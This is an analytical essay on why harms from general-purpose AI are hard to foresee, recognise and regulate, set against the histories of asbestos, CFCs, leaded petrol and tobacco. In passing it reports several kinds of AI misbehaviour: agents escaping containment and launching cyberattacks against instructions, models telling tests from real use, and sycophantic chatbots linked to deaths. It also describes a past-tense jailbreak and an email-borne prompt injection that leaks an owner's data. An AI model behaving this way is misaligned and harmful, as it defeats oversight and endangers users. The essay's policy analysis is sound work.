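# Why AI harms are hard to foresee, recognise and regulate: incomplete knowledge, delayed recognition and systems that change after release

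## The argument and the terms it uses

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) can do many kinds of task in many settings, while narrow AI does a single job, such as playing chess or ranking search results. Chatbots are the most familiar form of general-purpose AI. More than a billion people use conversational AI each week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. Many researchers and official bodies argue that governments will find general-purpose AI unusually hard to govern because nobody knows enough about its effects when decisions have to be made. Their argument contains three claims, any one of which could be true without the others.

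One claim is that developers and regulators lack the knowledge to foresee the harms of general-purpose AI before its release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes, for instance, how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

Another difficulty is that people are late to recognise harm once it has begun. Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, already have tens of millions of users, but researchers have done little of the long-term study that could reveal the cumulative effects of sustained chatbot use.

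The remaining claim is that systems change after release in ways their makers did not predict. Researchers gave language models further training to make them sound warmer, as a company might do with a chatbot already on the market. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on standard tests.

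Parts of the argument are several years old. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues warned in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that dangerous capabilities can arise in a model unexpectedly, and that its assessed risk may change after release as people learn more about it or find ways to enhance it. Several of these authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so the admission that these risks are hard to predict came partly from AI developers' own staff.

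### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Engineers build it using deep learning instead of writing its rules by hand. In deep learning, a training procedure runs very many examples through a network of simple processing units and, when the output is wrong, adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. A general-purpose model has billions or trillions of weights, and researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Harms are hard to foresee partly because the people who built the model cannot tell what it will do by examining it.

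A system is the product that a company builds around one or more models. In Bengio and colleagues' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The difference matters for testing because someone can change the system, for example by adding memory or a new tool, without changing the model. An agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction.

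Developers build an AI model in several stages before release, though the stages overlap in practice. They collect and filter examples, mostly from the internet. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which gives it a broad range of information. In post-training they refine the model, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they do not, and alternate between refining and testing until they are satisfied with the results. The mathematical goal they set only partly matches what they want. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word of a text, while its developers want it to be accurate and helpful.

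The developer next combines the model with other software and releases the system, making it available for real use. A system in real use is "deployed". After release, developers gather feedback, fine-tune the model (train it further on selected data) and connect it to databases of recent facts. Some developers also publish a model's weights for anyone to download. Other people can then modify this "open-weight" model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it.

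Developers here are the organisations that design, build or adapt models and systems. Deployers are the organisations that use a system to serve their own customers or staff. A bank is a deployer when it runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model. Regulators are the public authorities that write or enforce the rules for both. One is the European Union's AI Office. The companies that signed the EU's code of practice have promised to report serious incidents to it.

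A developer knows what data it used, which safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests, and it keeps much of this to itself. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. The claim that AI harms are hard to foresee therefore has a strong version, in which nobody knows, and a weaker one, in which the developer knows and the regulator does not. More research would help when nobody knows, while disclosure would do much to fix the problem when only the developer does.

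### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Nobody knows" can mean different things. Under risk, people know the possible outcomes and their odds, such as the one-in-six chance of rolling a six with a fair die. Under uncertainty, they know the outcomes but not the odds. Someone buying a used car from a stranger knows that the gearbox may fail, but not how likely that is. Under ignorance, they do not know all the possible outcomes. For example, a patient may take certain statins with grapefruit juice without knowing that the juice can raise the level of the drug in his blood, so he never considers the odds of that happening.

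Bengio and colleagues use "risk" more loosely, to mean the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, and much of what they call risk is uncertainty in the stricter sense. For example, the companies that worried about biological weapons could name the outcome but could not give it a dependable probability. Bengio and colleagues also describe ignorance when they doubt that safeguards will hold against "unknown unknowns".

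The distinction matters for testing. A developer can design a test for a harm it has thought of, but when a product does many tasks for many kinds of people, the list of possible harms has no obvious end. For example, researchers found that they could get past a model's safety training by rewriting a harmful request in the past tense. Any developer who had thought of this could have tested it in an afternoon.

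Knowledge also varies from one harm to the next. Bengio and colleagues regard the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as robust, but for dangers that may come with future capabilities they rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further when he launched the Panel's report in July 2026, saying "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). He was urging governments not to wait, so he had reason to stress what scientists have already established. His remark is still a fair objection to any blanket claim of ignorance, because such a claim makes sense only when it is made about a specific harm.

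### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers have to make decisions about general-purpose AI while its capabilities change quickly and evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. If policymakers act early, they may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm themselves, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious damage. The problem is related to the older Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to change before anyone knows its effects and hard to change once they do.

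This formulation comes from a report for policymakers that governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 30 people wrote the second edition (2026), with guidance from over 100 experts. Some of these experts sat on an advisory panel that gave only technical feedback. Over 30 governments and international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the EU, each named a member of the panel. Reviewers from civil society and from companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI also commented on drafts. The writers had full discretion over the content, and the report recommends no policies.

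All this makes the report a good guide to what a broad group of specialists accepts, but because it is a synthesis, it can be no more reliable on any given point than the studies it draws on. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, on the ground that the dilemma is most acute where scientific understanding is most limited. Anyone who read it as a survey of all the harm AI does would therefore underestimate what people know.

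Knowledge about AI also goes out of date quickly. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl acknowledged this in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, when they published an interim update to the report's first edition. The 2026 edition relies on evidence published before December 2025, and its writers judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described agents from leading companies that had broken out of their containment and launched cyberattacks, against instructions. These incidents did not amount to a permanent loss of control, but the evidence had changed considerably in under a year.

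In the UN Panel's version of the dilemma, policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may get it too late to use it. This version leans towards acting early because it leaves out the risk of acting wrongly, which is half of the dilemma as Bengio and colleagues put it. Although the United Nations (2026) describes the Panel as 40 scientists and experts who serve in a personal capacity, the two bodies are not independent sources. Bengio is one of the Panel's two chairs, several other members advised on the *International AI Safety Report*, and the Panel cites that report. The Panel adds its own judgement that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable", based on harder and more realistic tests, methods for inspecting the inside of models, and post-market monitoring, the systematic collection of evidence about a product after it has gone on sale.

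### How the claims depend on one another

A made-up case shows why late recognition matters so much. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year. A developer that watched 1,000 people use it for a year before release would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no cases. Among a billion users, the same harm would affect about 10,000 people a year. If somebody notices after three months and the developer fixes the fault at once, there will have been about 2,500 cases, compared with 50,000 if recognition takes five years. The developer knew equally little at release in both scenarios, so the difference is due entirely to the delay.

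If harms were recognised quickly, failing to foresee them would therefore matter much less. Developers could release a system, watch for harms and correct them, as software companies do with ordinary bugs. This approach would fail for harms so grave that one occurrence is too many, and for open-weight models, because people who have downloaded a faulty version can keep using it.

AI systems can also change after release, a separate difficulty that better testing beforehand would not remove. Even a perfect test, which listed every harm a system could do and the correct odds of each, would describe the system only with the tools, memory and training it had that day. Later, the developer might update the model, a deployer might fine-tune it, or an agent might store something in its memory that affects how it handles the next task. The test results would then describe an earlier version of the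 system. Testing again would be enough if the developer knew about the change and could still access the altered copy.

The word "unpredicted" is important here, because developers often update their products, and an update that does what they intended does not support the claim. Developers need to be able to make such updates to repair faults they discover once a product is in use.

### What could confirm or refute each claim

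One could test the claim about foresight by comparing what developers and regulators expected before release with what happened afterwards. Harms that nobody had listed would support the claim. So would a wide evaluation gap, which is the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it behaves in real use. Bengio and colleagues find such a gap. Tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, and they may also miss dangers, since models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use. Forecasts that came true would count against the claim, but only if they were specific, because almost any later event will fit a warning that people might misuse AI. The biological weapons example supports the claim less than it seems to, because the companies had foreseen the possibility but did not know how likely it was. Internal company documents could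 settle other cases by showing that a developer knew of a harm and did not tell the regulator.

Testing the claim that AI harms are recognised late requires dates. Detection delay is the time from a technology's first wide use to the first credible warning of a harm, and response delay is the time from that warning to effective control. Better detection would not help if a government ignored a prompt warning. Incident reports, which record events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, can supply the warning. Establishing the cause usually takes long-term studies that compare users with similar people who are not users. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI states that there are links between sycophantic chatbots, which reinforce users' existing beliefs whether or not they are accurate, and several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. These links are a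 warning, but they do not show how often such incidents happen or how many would have happened without the chatbots.

Consistently short delays in recognising harms would be evidence against the claim that harms are recognised late. But researchers can measure the delay only for harms that somebody has already recognised, so the slowest cases are missing from the data and the average delay comes out too short. A lack of long-term studies, as with the companion apps, means that a harm could be going unnoticed, but does not show whether one is.

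To test the claim about change, researchers can run identical tests on a system at release and after months of use, or let an agent learn in a laboratory and measure its safety before and after. If the system's behaviour stays the same, or changes as its makers predicted, the claim fails for that system. Surprising behaviour during use does not by itself establish the claim, because the agent may have been capable of it at release and the testers may have missed it. In that case, the behaviour is evidence of poor foresight rather than change. To distinguish between the two, an investigator needs records of versions, tools and stored memory. Outsiders seldom have these records because most developers publish little about how they build, test and deploy their most advanced systems.

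## Theory: why control is easy early but knowledge comes late

The idea that people learn about a technology's harms too late to prevent them is much older than chatbots. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, he argued, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. He thought that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, it is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify interfering. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

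### How a technology becomes hard to control

Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its makers could still have changed almost anything about it, but they could not have foreseen its effects on society. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, lists air pollution and lead in petrol among the problems that nobody could have anticipated. People did worry that year about harms they could see from the roadside. According to Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament, one MP wanted the government to consider warning manufacturers that it would stop registering cars capable of more than 20 miles an hour. Another complained that fast cars stirred up dust and destroyed road surfaces. Leaded petrol did not go on sale until the 1920s, so even a careful study of the cars of 1908 would have missed it.

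A young technology's effects are hard to know partly because its makers are still changing it and much of the harm depends on how many people will use it and how they will rearrange their lives around it. Those rearrangements later make the technology harder to control. Once people have built suburbs and filling stations for drivers, a government that wants to change the car has to change those too, and the companies and workers who make their living from the technology will resist.

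In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) think later readers have neglected other obstacles that Collingridge described. Competing firms or countries may put all their effort into improving the same design, so that nobody explores the alternatives. Experts who have committed themselves to a technology may play down criticism of it. Large installations that take years to build and need special infrastructure are expensive to abandon. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners who fear shortages forecast high growth in demand and build power stations to meet it, and consumers then use more electricity because it is plentiful. The forecast seems to have been right, although the building programme helped create the demand.

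### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought it hopeless to predict the effects of a new technology, though most attempts to escape the dilemma try to improve prediction. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he held that nobody can prove a decision right in advance. He therefore advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and cheaply and correct at little expense. In practice this means keeping several options open, preferring many small units to a few huge ones, and watching for errors throughout the technology's use. Collingridge accepted that flexibility usually costs money. A town that buys ten small generators instead of one large power station may pay more for its electricity, but it can scrap one generator without losing all its power.

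Croy objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on flexibility without some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution, because people had neither the idea nor the instruments. Croy also argues that although mistakes are certain, they may be trivial, and that it can be reasonable to accept a less flexible approach when a problem is as urgent as finding a cure for AIDS. Collingridge had argued in a later book that one can judge a system's flexibility by examining the system alone, without knowing what conditions it will face.

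Both men's arguments have some merit when applied to AI. A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to correct than an open-weight one, and we can see this without forecasting any harm. But a government that banned developers from publishing weights would give up real benefits, including outside research on the models, and it could not tell whether the ban was justified without some idea of how bad the mistakes might be.

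Croy answers that foresight comes in degrees, and he doubts that every technology that looks new is equally unpredictable. People in 1990 could forecast the consequences of adopting electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of adopting the car. When knowledge is scarce, he recommends developing several alternatives at once and making sure that some of them are easy to correct. Neither he nor Collingridge settles who should make these choices. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted the people a technology affects to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against more powerful interests.

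### Parson's six types of risk

According to *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010), the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumption about knowledge is that people will understand a new technology's risks as poorly as they understand the technology itself. Edward Parson shows in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that this need not be so. He was writing in the mid-2010s and had several more decades of experience to draw on than Collingridge had.

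Parson examines the conditions for knowledge and control separately. Knowledge means understanding what the risks are, which activities affect them and how, and what it would cost to intervene. Control means having the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to intervene. Either can be strong when the other is weak, and Parson uses the combinations to explain why societies have managed some risks much better than others.

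Most of the successes Parson describes involve familiar mechanisms of harm. A factory may use a new process, but if it burns fuel, chemists already know roughly what will come out of the chimney and what it will do. Regulation still lags, as when governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up. Campaigners for control tend to lose the early arguments and win later ones, as the pollution grows and engineers show that they can reduce it at moderate cost. Parson counts this as success only if the environment is resilient enough to recover in the meantime.

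Societies have also done well with some complex systems that carry a small chance of a terrible failure, such as nuclear power and civil aviation. Knowledge is weak because engineers cannot calculate every way such a system might fail, but control is strong for three reasons. Engineers can build several layers of protection into the equipment and daily routines, a fairly small number of competent organisations run the facilities, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle.

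Parson is more tentative about his remaining group of successes, which involve extreme risks from scientific research itself. In the early 1970s some biologists feared that the first experiments in recombinant DNA, which combine genetic material from different organisms, might release something catastrophic. Other experts thought the danger remote, and no one could settle the question beforehand. But public agencies paid for much of the work and the researchers knew one another, so they could stop, assess the risk and resume under tighter laboratory rules. No catastrophe followed. Parson admits that this may have been good management or luck, and that the risk assessment may have been little more than a ritual.

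Parson's first hard cases are harms that work by a newly discovered mechanism. Los Angeles had been full of cars for years before a chemist showed in the 1950s how their exhaust formed smog, and the damage that CFCs do to the ozone layer came as a similar surprise. Scientists at first disagree sincerely about such a discovery, and companies that stand to lose add their own arguments, which outsiders struggle to tell from the scientific ones. He concludes that a new mechanism of harm is a better predictor of trouble than a new technology.

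Other risks are hard to manage because they depend on how people respond. When cars use less fuel, people drive more, which can cancel up to a third of the saving. Smartphones have affected road safety and the social lives of adolescents in ways that examining their circuits would not have revealed. Parson expects this problem above all from technologies with many uses. Regulators then have to control people's behaviour instead of the product, and enforcing such controls is difficult and often conflicts with personal liberty.

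The last hard type consists of technologies so loosely defined that one name covers very different activities. Parson puts AI here, along with synthetic biology, nanotechnology and several others. People argue about the name, and a law based on it may cover harmless activities while missing dangerous ones. Legislators may also draw a fixed boundary that researchers soon get around, as happened with attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research.

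### Where general-purpose AI falls

Parson says little about AI, and he wrote before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. "General-purpose AI" is also a narrower category than the one he had in mind, since it leaves out chess programs and search rankings, but its range of uses is even less settled. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) likens general-purpose AI to infrastructure because organisations in many sectors build it into their work.

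*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) uses policing to explain why it is harder to learn how well a general-purpose model works than a tool built for one job. The builders of a face-matching tool have to decide what counts as a correct match before they can train it. They can then count its errors and compare the error rates for different ethnic groups, and what one police force learns about the tool is useful to another force that uses it for the same job. A general-purpose model has no fixed job. An officer can ask it to summarise a witness statement in the morning and to rank child-protection referrals in the afternoon, just by writing a new request. There is also no agreed standard for judging whether a summary is correct, and a summary can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true.

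The contrast between narrow and general-purpose AI is a little too sharp. Relins and Birks acknowledge that narrow AI has a poor record in criminal justice, even though it is easier to test. And a police force that used a general-purpose model only to copy dates from forms could measure its errors much as it would with a narrow tool. But Relins and Birks analyse the model rather than each use of it, and a force that tested one use would still know little about the next one its officers thought of.

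Parson's types describe risks better than they describe whole technologies, and general-purpose AI poses risks of several types. Data centres' electricity use is a familiar risk, and so is fraud, even when a chatbot writes the letters. The harms from companion apps are of the type that depends on social response, because the effect of a simulated friend depends on what it displaces in the user's life. If chatbots turn out to cause mental illness in a way that psychiatrists have not yet described, that would be a new mechanism.

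General-purpose AI also has some of the features that made aviation manageable. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator would have few organisations to watch. But the other advantages are missing, because layers of protection do little once people can download a model and remove them, and AI has no shared goal as widely accepted as preventing aircraft crashes. The controls that worked for recombinant DNA are also weaker for AI, since companies fund most frontier research and public funding agencies have less influence over it.

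For the hard types, Parson proposes to improve knowledge by letting risk assessors explore speculative dangers in a disciplined way, for instance by asking how people might want to use a new capability. He would improve control by giving technically competent bodies more authority to intervene early, with the power to loosen or tighten the rules as they learn. He concedes that this would shift some power from elected legislators to experts and raise difficult questions about accountability.

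### Ignorance that research cannot remove

Parson treats weak knowledge mainly as something people can improve. The sociologists White and Lidskog (2021) are less hopeful. In *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, they argue that ignorance, by which they mean everything people don't know, is a normal part of every decision about AI, and that regulators should plan for it because research will never remove it all.

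White and Lidskog set out three limits, one of which is that nobody can know everything about how an AI system will behave before people use it. Testing takes time and money, and the inner workings of a trained network do not translate into human terms. They retell the story of a student who trained a program to pick out photographs of animals. The program had learned to detect blurred backgrounds, because photographers often blur the background to make an animal stand out. Testers who used only such photographs would have thought it worked.

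Learning more about AI also reveals more that people do not know. When researchers discover that a network relies on backgrounds, they have to ask what else it relies on. White and Lidskog call this awareness of one's own ignorance "non-knowledge" and consider it useful because it can show regulators where to be careful.

They borrow the term "nescience" for the unknown unknowns that lie beyond this. People may discover some of these afterwards but cannot anticipate them. White and Lidskog conclude that anyone who uses AI should limit in advance how much damage it could do, whatever the cause. A hospital could do this by having a nurse confirm every dose that a program suggests, even if no one knows how the program might go wrong.

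The limits differ in strength. More money would ease the practical part of the first, and better methods for inspecting networks would ease the rest. The claim about unknown unknowns is true almost by definition, and it applies to every technology. It shows that some ignorance will remain, but not that AI leaves more of it than other technologies do, or that what remains is dangerous. Anyone arguing that AI is a special case has to point to particular features of the technology.

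### Surprises during use

In 2023, when GPT-4 was new, Anderljung and colleagues described an "unexpected capabilities problem". They argued that developers can predict a model's overall performance better than its particular abilities. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but some abilities, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Persian, had seemed to appear quite suddenly as models grew. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that researchers already disputed whether these abilities really appeared suddenly.

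The argument also holds without sudden jumps in ability, because users can discover abilities that a model already has. People found, for example, that models solved problems better when asked to reason step by step. Giving a model a search engine or a calculator can also extend what it can do. Faults can stay hidden in the same way. Years after the release of GPT-3, a user noticed that the meaningless string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of what it can do. If he is right, release is part of the testing, and Collingridge's early period, when control is still easy, ends before the evidence is available.

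The "deployment safety problem" is that developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model even when they know about the danger. Attackers keep finding new ways around the safeguards. For example, they can hide instructions in an email that make an AI assistant send them its owner's private data when it reads the message. Often the harm also depends on circumstances that the developer cannot see. For example, an office manager and a propagandist can both use a model's skill at writing persuasive text. Parson makes a similar point about versatile technologies, but AI developers also have to guard against abilities they do not know the model has.

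Anderljung and colleagues also described how quickly models spread. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its model LLaMA to approved researchers, and within about a week people had posted them on public websites. Collingridge thought that control becomes slow and expensive as society grows dependent on a technology, which usually takes years. But Meta lost control of copies of LLaMA within days, before anyone had come to depend on them. Collingridge's theory therefore needs an addition to cover products that people can copy at almost no cost.

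### Four groups of obstacles

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses similar problems in more detail. Bengio and colleagues sort ten obstacles into four groups, two that mainly weaken knowledge and two that mainly weaken control. They note that the obstacles to control would remain even if the evidence were available.

Gaps in scientific understanding include the difficulty of tracing how a model reaches its output and the "evaluation gap" between a model's test results and its behaviour in use. Regulators of older safety-critical industries can often require a system to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give a dependable figure of that kind for an AI system. Safeguards that work in English may fail in a language that was rare in the training data. In one medical study, models that did well on standard tests still gave some unsafe or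 ambiguous answers when researchers examined more than 300,000 real interactions.

Another group concerns information that companies have and others lack. Developers may have good reasons not to disclose their training data, such as protecting trade secrets. But filtering the data can prevent a model from learning about biological threats, and a regulator who cannot see the data cannot check whether anyone has filtered it. Outsiders also cannot easily repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Collingridge's dilemma does not fit this situation well, because a company that finds a fault before release has both knowledge and control but may lack a reason to act.

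Market failure explains why a developer may lack an incentive to prevent harm. When someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of a person without consent, the victim is harmed and the developer is not. A company that delays a product for further tests may lose customers to a less careful rival, and governments that see AI as a strategic asset are also tempted to avoid such delays. The threat of lawsuits could strengthen the incentive, but it is unclear how well existing law will work when responsibility is spread among the developer, the company that built the application, the deployer and the user.

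The last group concerns institutions. The best AI systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) calls this the "pacing problem" and says that it makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. The two problems are different, because a faster legislature would reduce the pacing problem but would still not know what to legislate against. Bengio and colleagues describe a rule that started to go out of date. Some governments impose duties on a developer according to how much computing power it used to train a model. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power when it answers, which such a rule does not count. This is the problem with fixed boundaries that Parson described.

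AI is also becoming entrenched in a way closer to what Collingridge described. A small number of models now support applications in health care, finance and education, so one fault can spread to all of them, and repairing it disrupts everyone who relies on the model. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but these mostly improve knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues consider them too recent to judge.

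### Testing the theory

Parson argues from experience that people can sometimes control a technology's harms. The United States and other industrial democracies have greatly reduced many kinds of pollution and have kept the risks of several new technologies low. Even one clear success would disprove the extreme form of the dilemma, in which nobody can ever control these harms because it is always either too early or too late.

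Collingridge did not make that claim, however. He wrote that control was "difficult, and not rarely impossible", and he would hardly have offered a remedy if he had thought it useless. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) adds that the dilemma comes from human decisions and institutions, which people can change. A more modest theory survives Parson's test. It holds that knowledge and control tend not to occur together, and that this tendency is stronger in some cases than in others.

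The modest version is more believable but harder to test. Parson sorted his cases after he knew how most of them had turned out, and anyone looking back at a success can find some favourable condition to explain it. He does not claim that his types are complete or that they never overlap. Some of his successes may also owe more to luck than he can tell, since an unlikely disaster may not happen for a few decades even if it is poorly controlled.

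A fairer test would classify a technology first and then wait for the results. Parson came close to this when he named AI among the fields likely to produce more high-stakes risks, driven by how people respond to new capabilities. If he was right, the harms of general-purpose AI should take longer to recognise, or be harder to control, than harms with familiar mechanisms. Testing this requires dated records of actual harms. Even then, the theory predicts no particular length of delay, so three months would fit it as well as thirty years.

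## History: how long other technologies' harms took to be recognised and controlled

Many older technologies have been in use long enough for historians to date the harm they did. The European Environment Agency, which supplies EU governments with environmental information, has published two collections of such histories. For the first, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), Harremoës, Gee and colleagues asked specialists in 14 hazards when the early warnings came, what people did about them and what followed. These dates give a detection delay and a response delay for each hazard.

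### A century of warnings about asbestos

Miners began digging white asbestos at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 volume, that officials ignored her report and two similar ones from 1909 and 1910, although nobody had refuted them.

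In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a patient who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man said that ten people had been working in the room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that he had heard factories now took considerable trouble to stop people inhaling the dust. Nobody checked the man's account of the nine deaths, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because of the health risk.

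Two British inspectors published the first health study of asbestos workers in 1930. About a quarter of the 363 people they examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did 66 per cent of those with 20 years or more in the job. The true rates were probably higher, because the study left out people who were already too ill to work. A year later Britain introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust. The rules covered parts of the manufacturing process but not the installers, who faced greater risks. The authorities brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968, and a complete ban did not take effect until 1999.

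The slow onset of asbestos diseases made delay easy to defend. Lung cancer usually appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathed the dust. By the time doctors could count the cases, factories had become less dusty, and a company could reply that the figures reflected past conditions. Testing that reply would take another 20 years or more, during which conditions would change again. Gee and Greenberg call this gap the "latency lacuna". Healthy survivors also gave false reassurance, because the workers who had died of asbestos disease were no longer there to be seen. When Gee visited asbestos factories in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, workers pointed to the retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party.

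Asbestos also caused a cancer that nobody had suspected: mesothelioma, a normally very rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. In 1960 doctors in South Africa published a study of 47 cases and found earlier contact with asbestos in all but two, including people who had played on waste dumps as children. A few months' exposure seemed to be enough, and the cancer took about 40 years on average to appear. No regulator could have written a rule against mesothelioma in 1931, but a government that enforced strict dust limits that year because of the asbestos disease it already knew about would have prevented many cases.

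### Harms that nobody had imagined

Chemical companies began making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1930s, and the gases became common in refrigerators and spray cans. They seemed an improvement because they were less hazardous in the usual ways than the substances they replaced. In 1974 scientists proposed that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it shields people from ultraviolet light. According to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, people had not realised before then that an ozone hole was possible. Researchers later found the hole over Antarctica more or less by luck, while studying something else.

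Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, although much of the science was still uncertain. Joe Farman, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, recalls in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that ministers meeting in Brussels in March 1989 accepted that production would have to stop altogether. According to a UN estimate cited in slides from CHE (2013), an environmental health network, action from 1987 onwards avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataract.

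Chemists knew from the start that CFCs did not occur in nature, broke down very slowly and would spread everywhere. The European Environment Agency argues that people could have deduced from this that any problem CFCs caused would take many years to go away. That was a reason to monitor the gases closely, though it would not have justified a ban in the 1930s.

Two medicines that pregnant women took show that a harm can take longer to recognise when it appears years after exposure. From the 1940s American doctors prescribed diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriages. A 1953 trial found that it did not work, but doctors kept prescribing it. In 1971 researchers linked it to a rare vaginal cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it, and the US regulator advised against its use in pregnancy the same year. Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in West Germany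 in 1957. It caused severe limb defects that were visible at birth, and in November 1961 a doctor identified the drug as the likely cause. The manufacturer withdrew it there within weeks. Both drugs caused rare and distinctive injuries, which made the link easier to spot, but the cancer caused by DES did not appear until the daughters were in their teens or twenties.

### Warnings that companies disputed

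Experts recognised the danger of leaded petrol without delay. In 1925, as companies were starting to market it widely in the United States, many warned a public hearing that the added lead was likely to damage people's health. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of the two collections, records that an alcohol additive would have worked equally well and that experts judged it cleaner. For several decades, almost no one independent of the industry studied the health risk. In the 1960s and 1970s, independent scientists found that the amounts of lead in people's bodies, which the industry had called normal, were hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution. Countries began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and nearly all had phased it out by 2012.

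Tobacco is the best-known example of an industry resisting evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested after vetoing an AI safety bill, recounts this history for lawmakers. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General endorsed it in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required each packet to carry one sentence saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for this single line and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the packet.

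Cigarette makers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty about the harms of smoking, even though their own research confirmed the danger. They also supported research organisations that called for further studies, which made the science look less settled than it was. "Doubt is our product," one executive wrote. The companies' internal documents came to light through lawsuits, which the four largest companies settled in 1998 with 52 state and territory attorneys general. Estimates of what the companies had to pay over the next 25 years range from $200 billion to $240 billion.

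The oil industry's record is similar. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil researchers later projected global warming with between 63 and 83 per cent accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. An engineer from Stanford University told the Institute's internal task force that climate change could halt the growth of the world economy. Six months later, in 1980, the Institute published a booklet that played down the risk.

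Other industries used some of the same methods. American beryllium producers hired public relations and "product defence" firms to contest evidence that the legal exposure limit failed to protect workers' lungs. In Japan, the chemical company Chisso hindered research into the mercury poisoning that its waste had caused at Minamata. Doctors identified the disease in 1956, but Chisso kept using the process that produced the mercury until 1968, under a government that put industrial growth first. Directors of Turner Brothers, the British asbestos company, requested a study that found long-serving workers had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer, then tried to suppress it.

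A company may ask for more evidence in good faith, since early studies are often wrong and the people who make a product may know good reasons to doubt them. Companies manufacture doubt when they publicly dispute what they have learned from their own research. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these a company is doing until a court or a whistleblower reveals its internal documents, which can take decades. Some people now accuse AI companies of calling for evidence to delay rules, and outsiders have the same difficulty judging that accusation.

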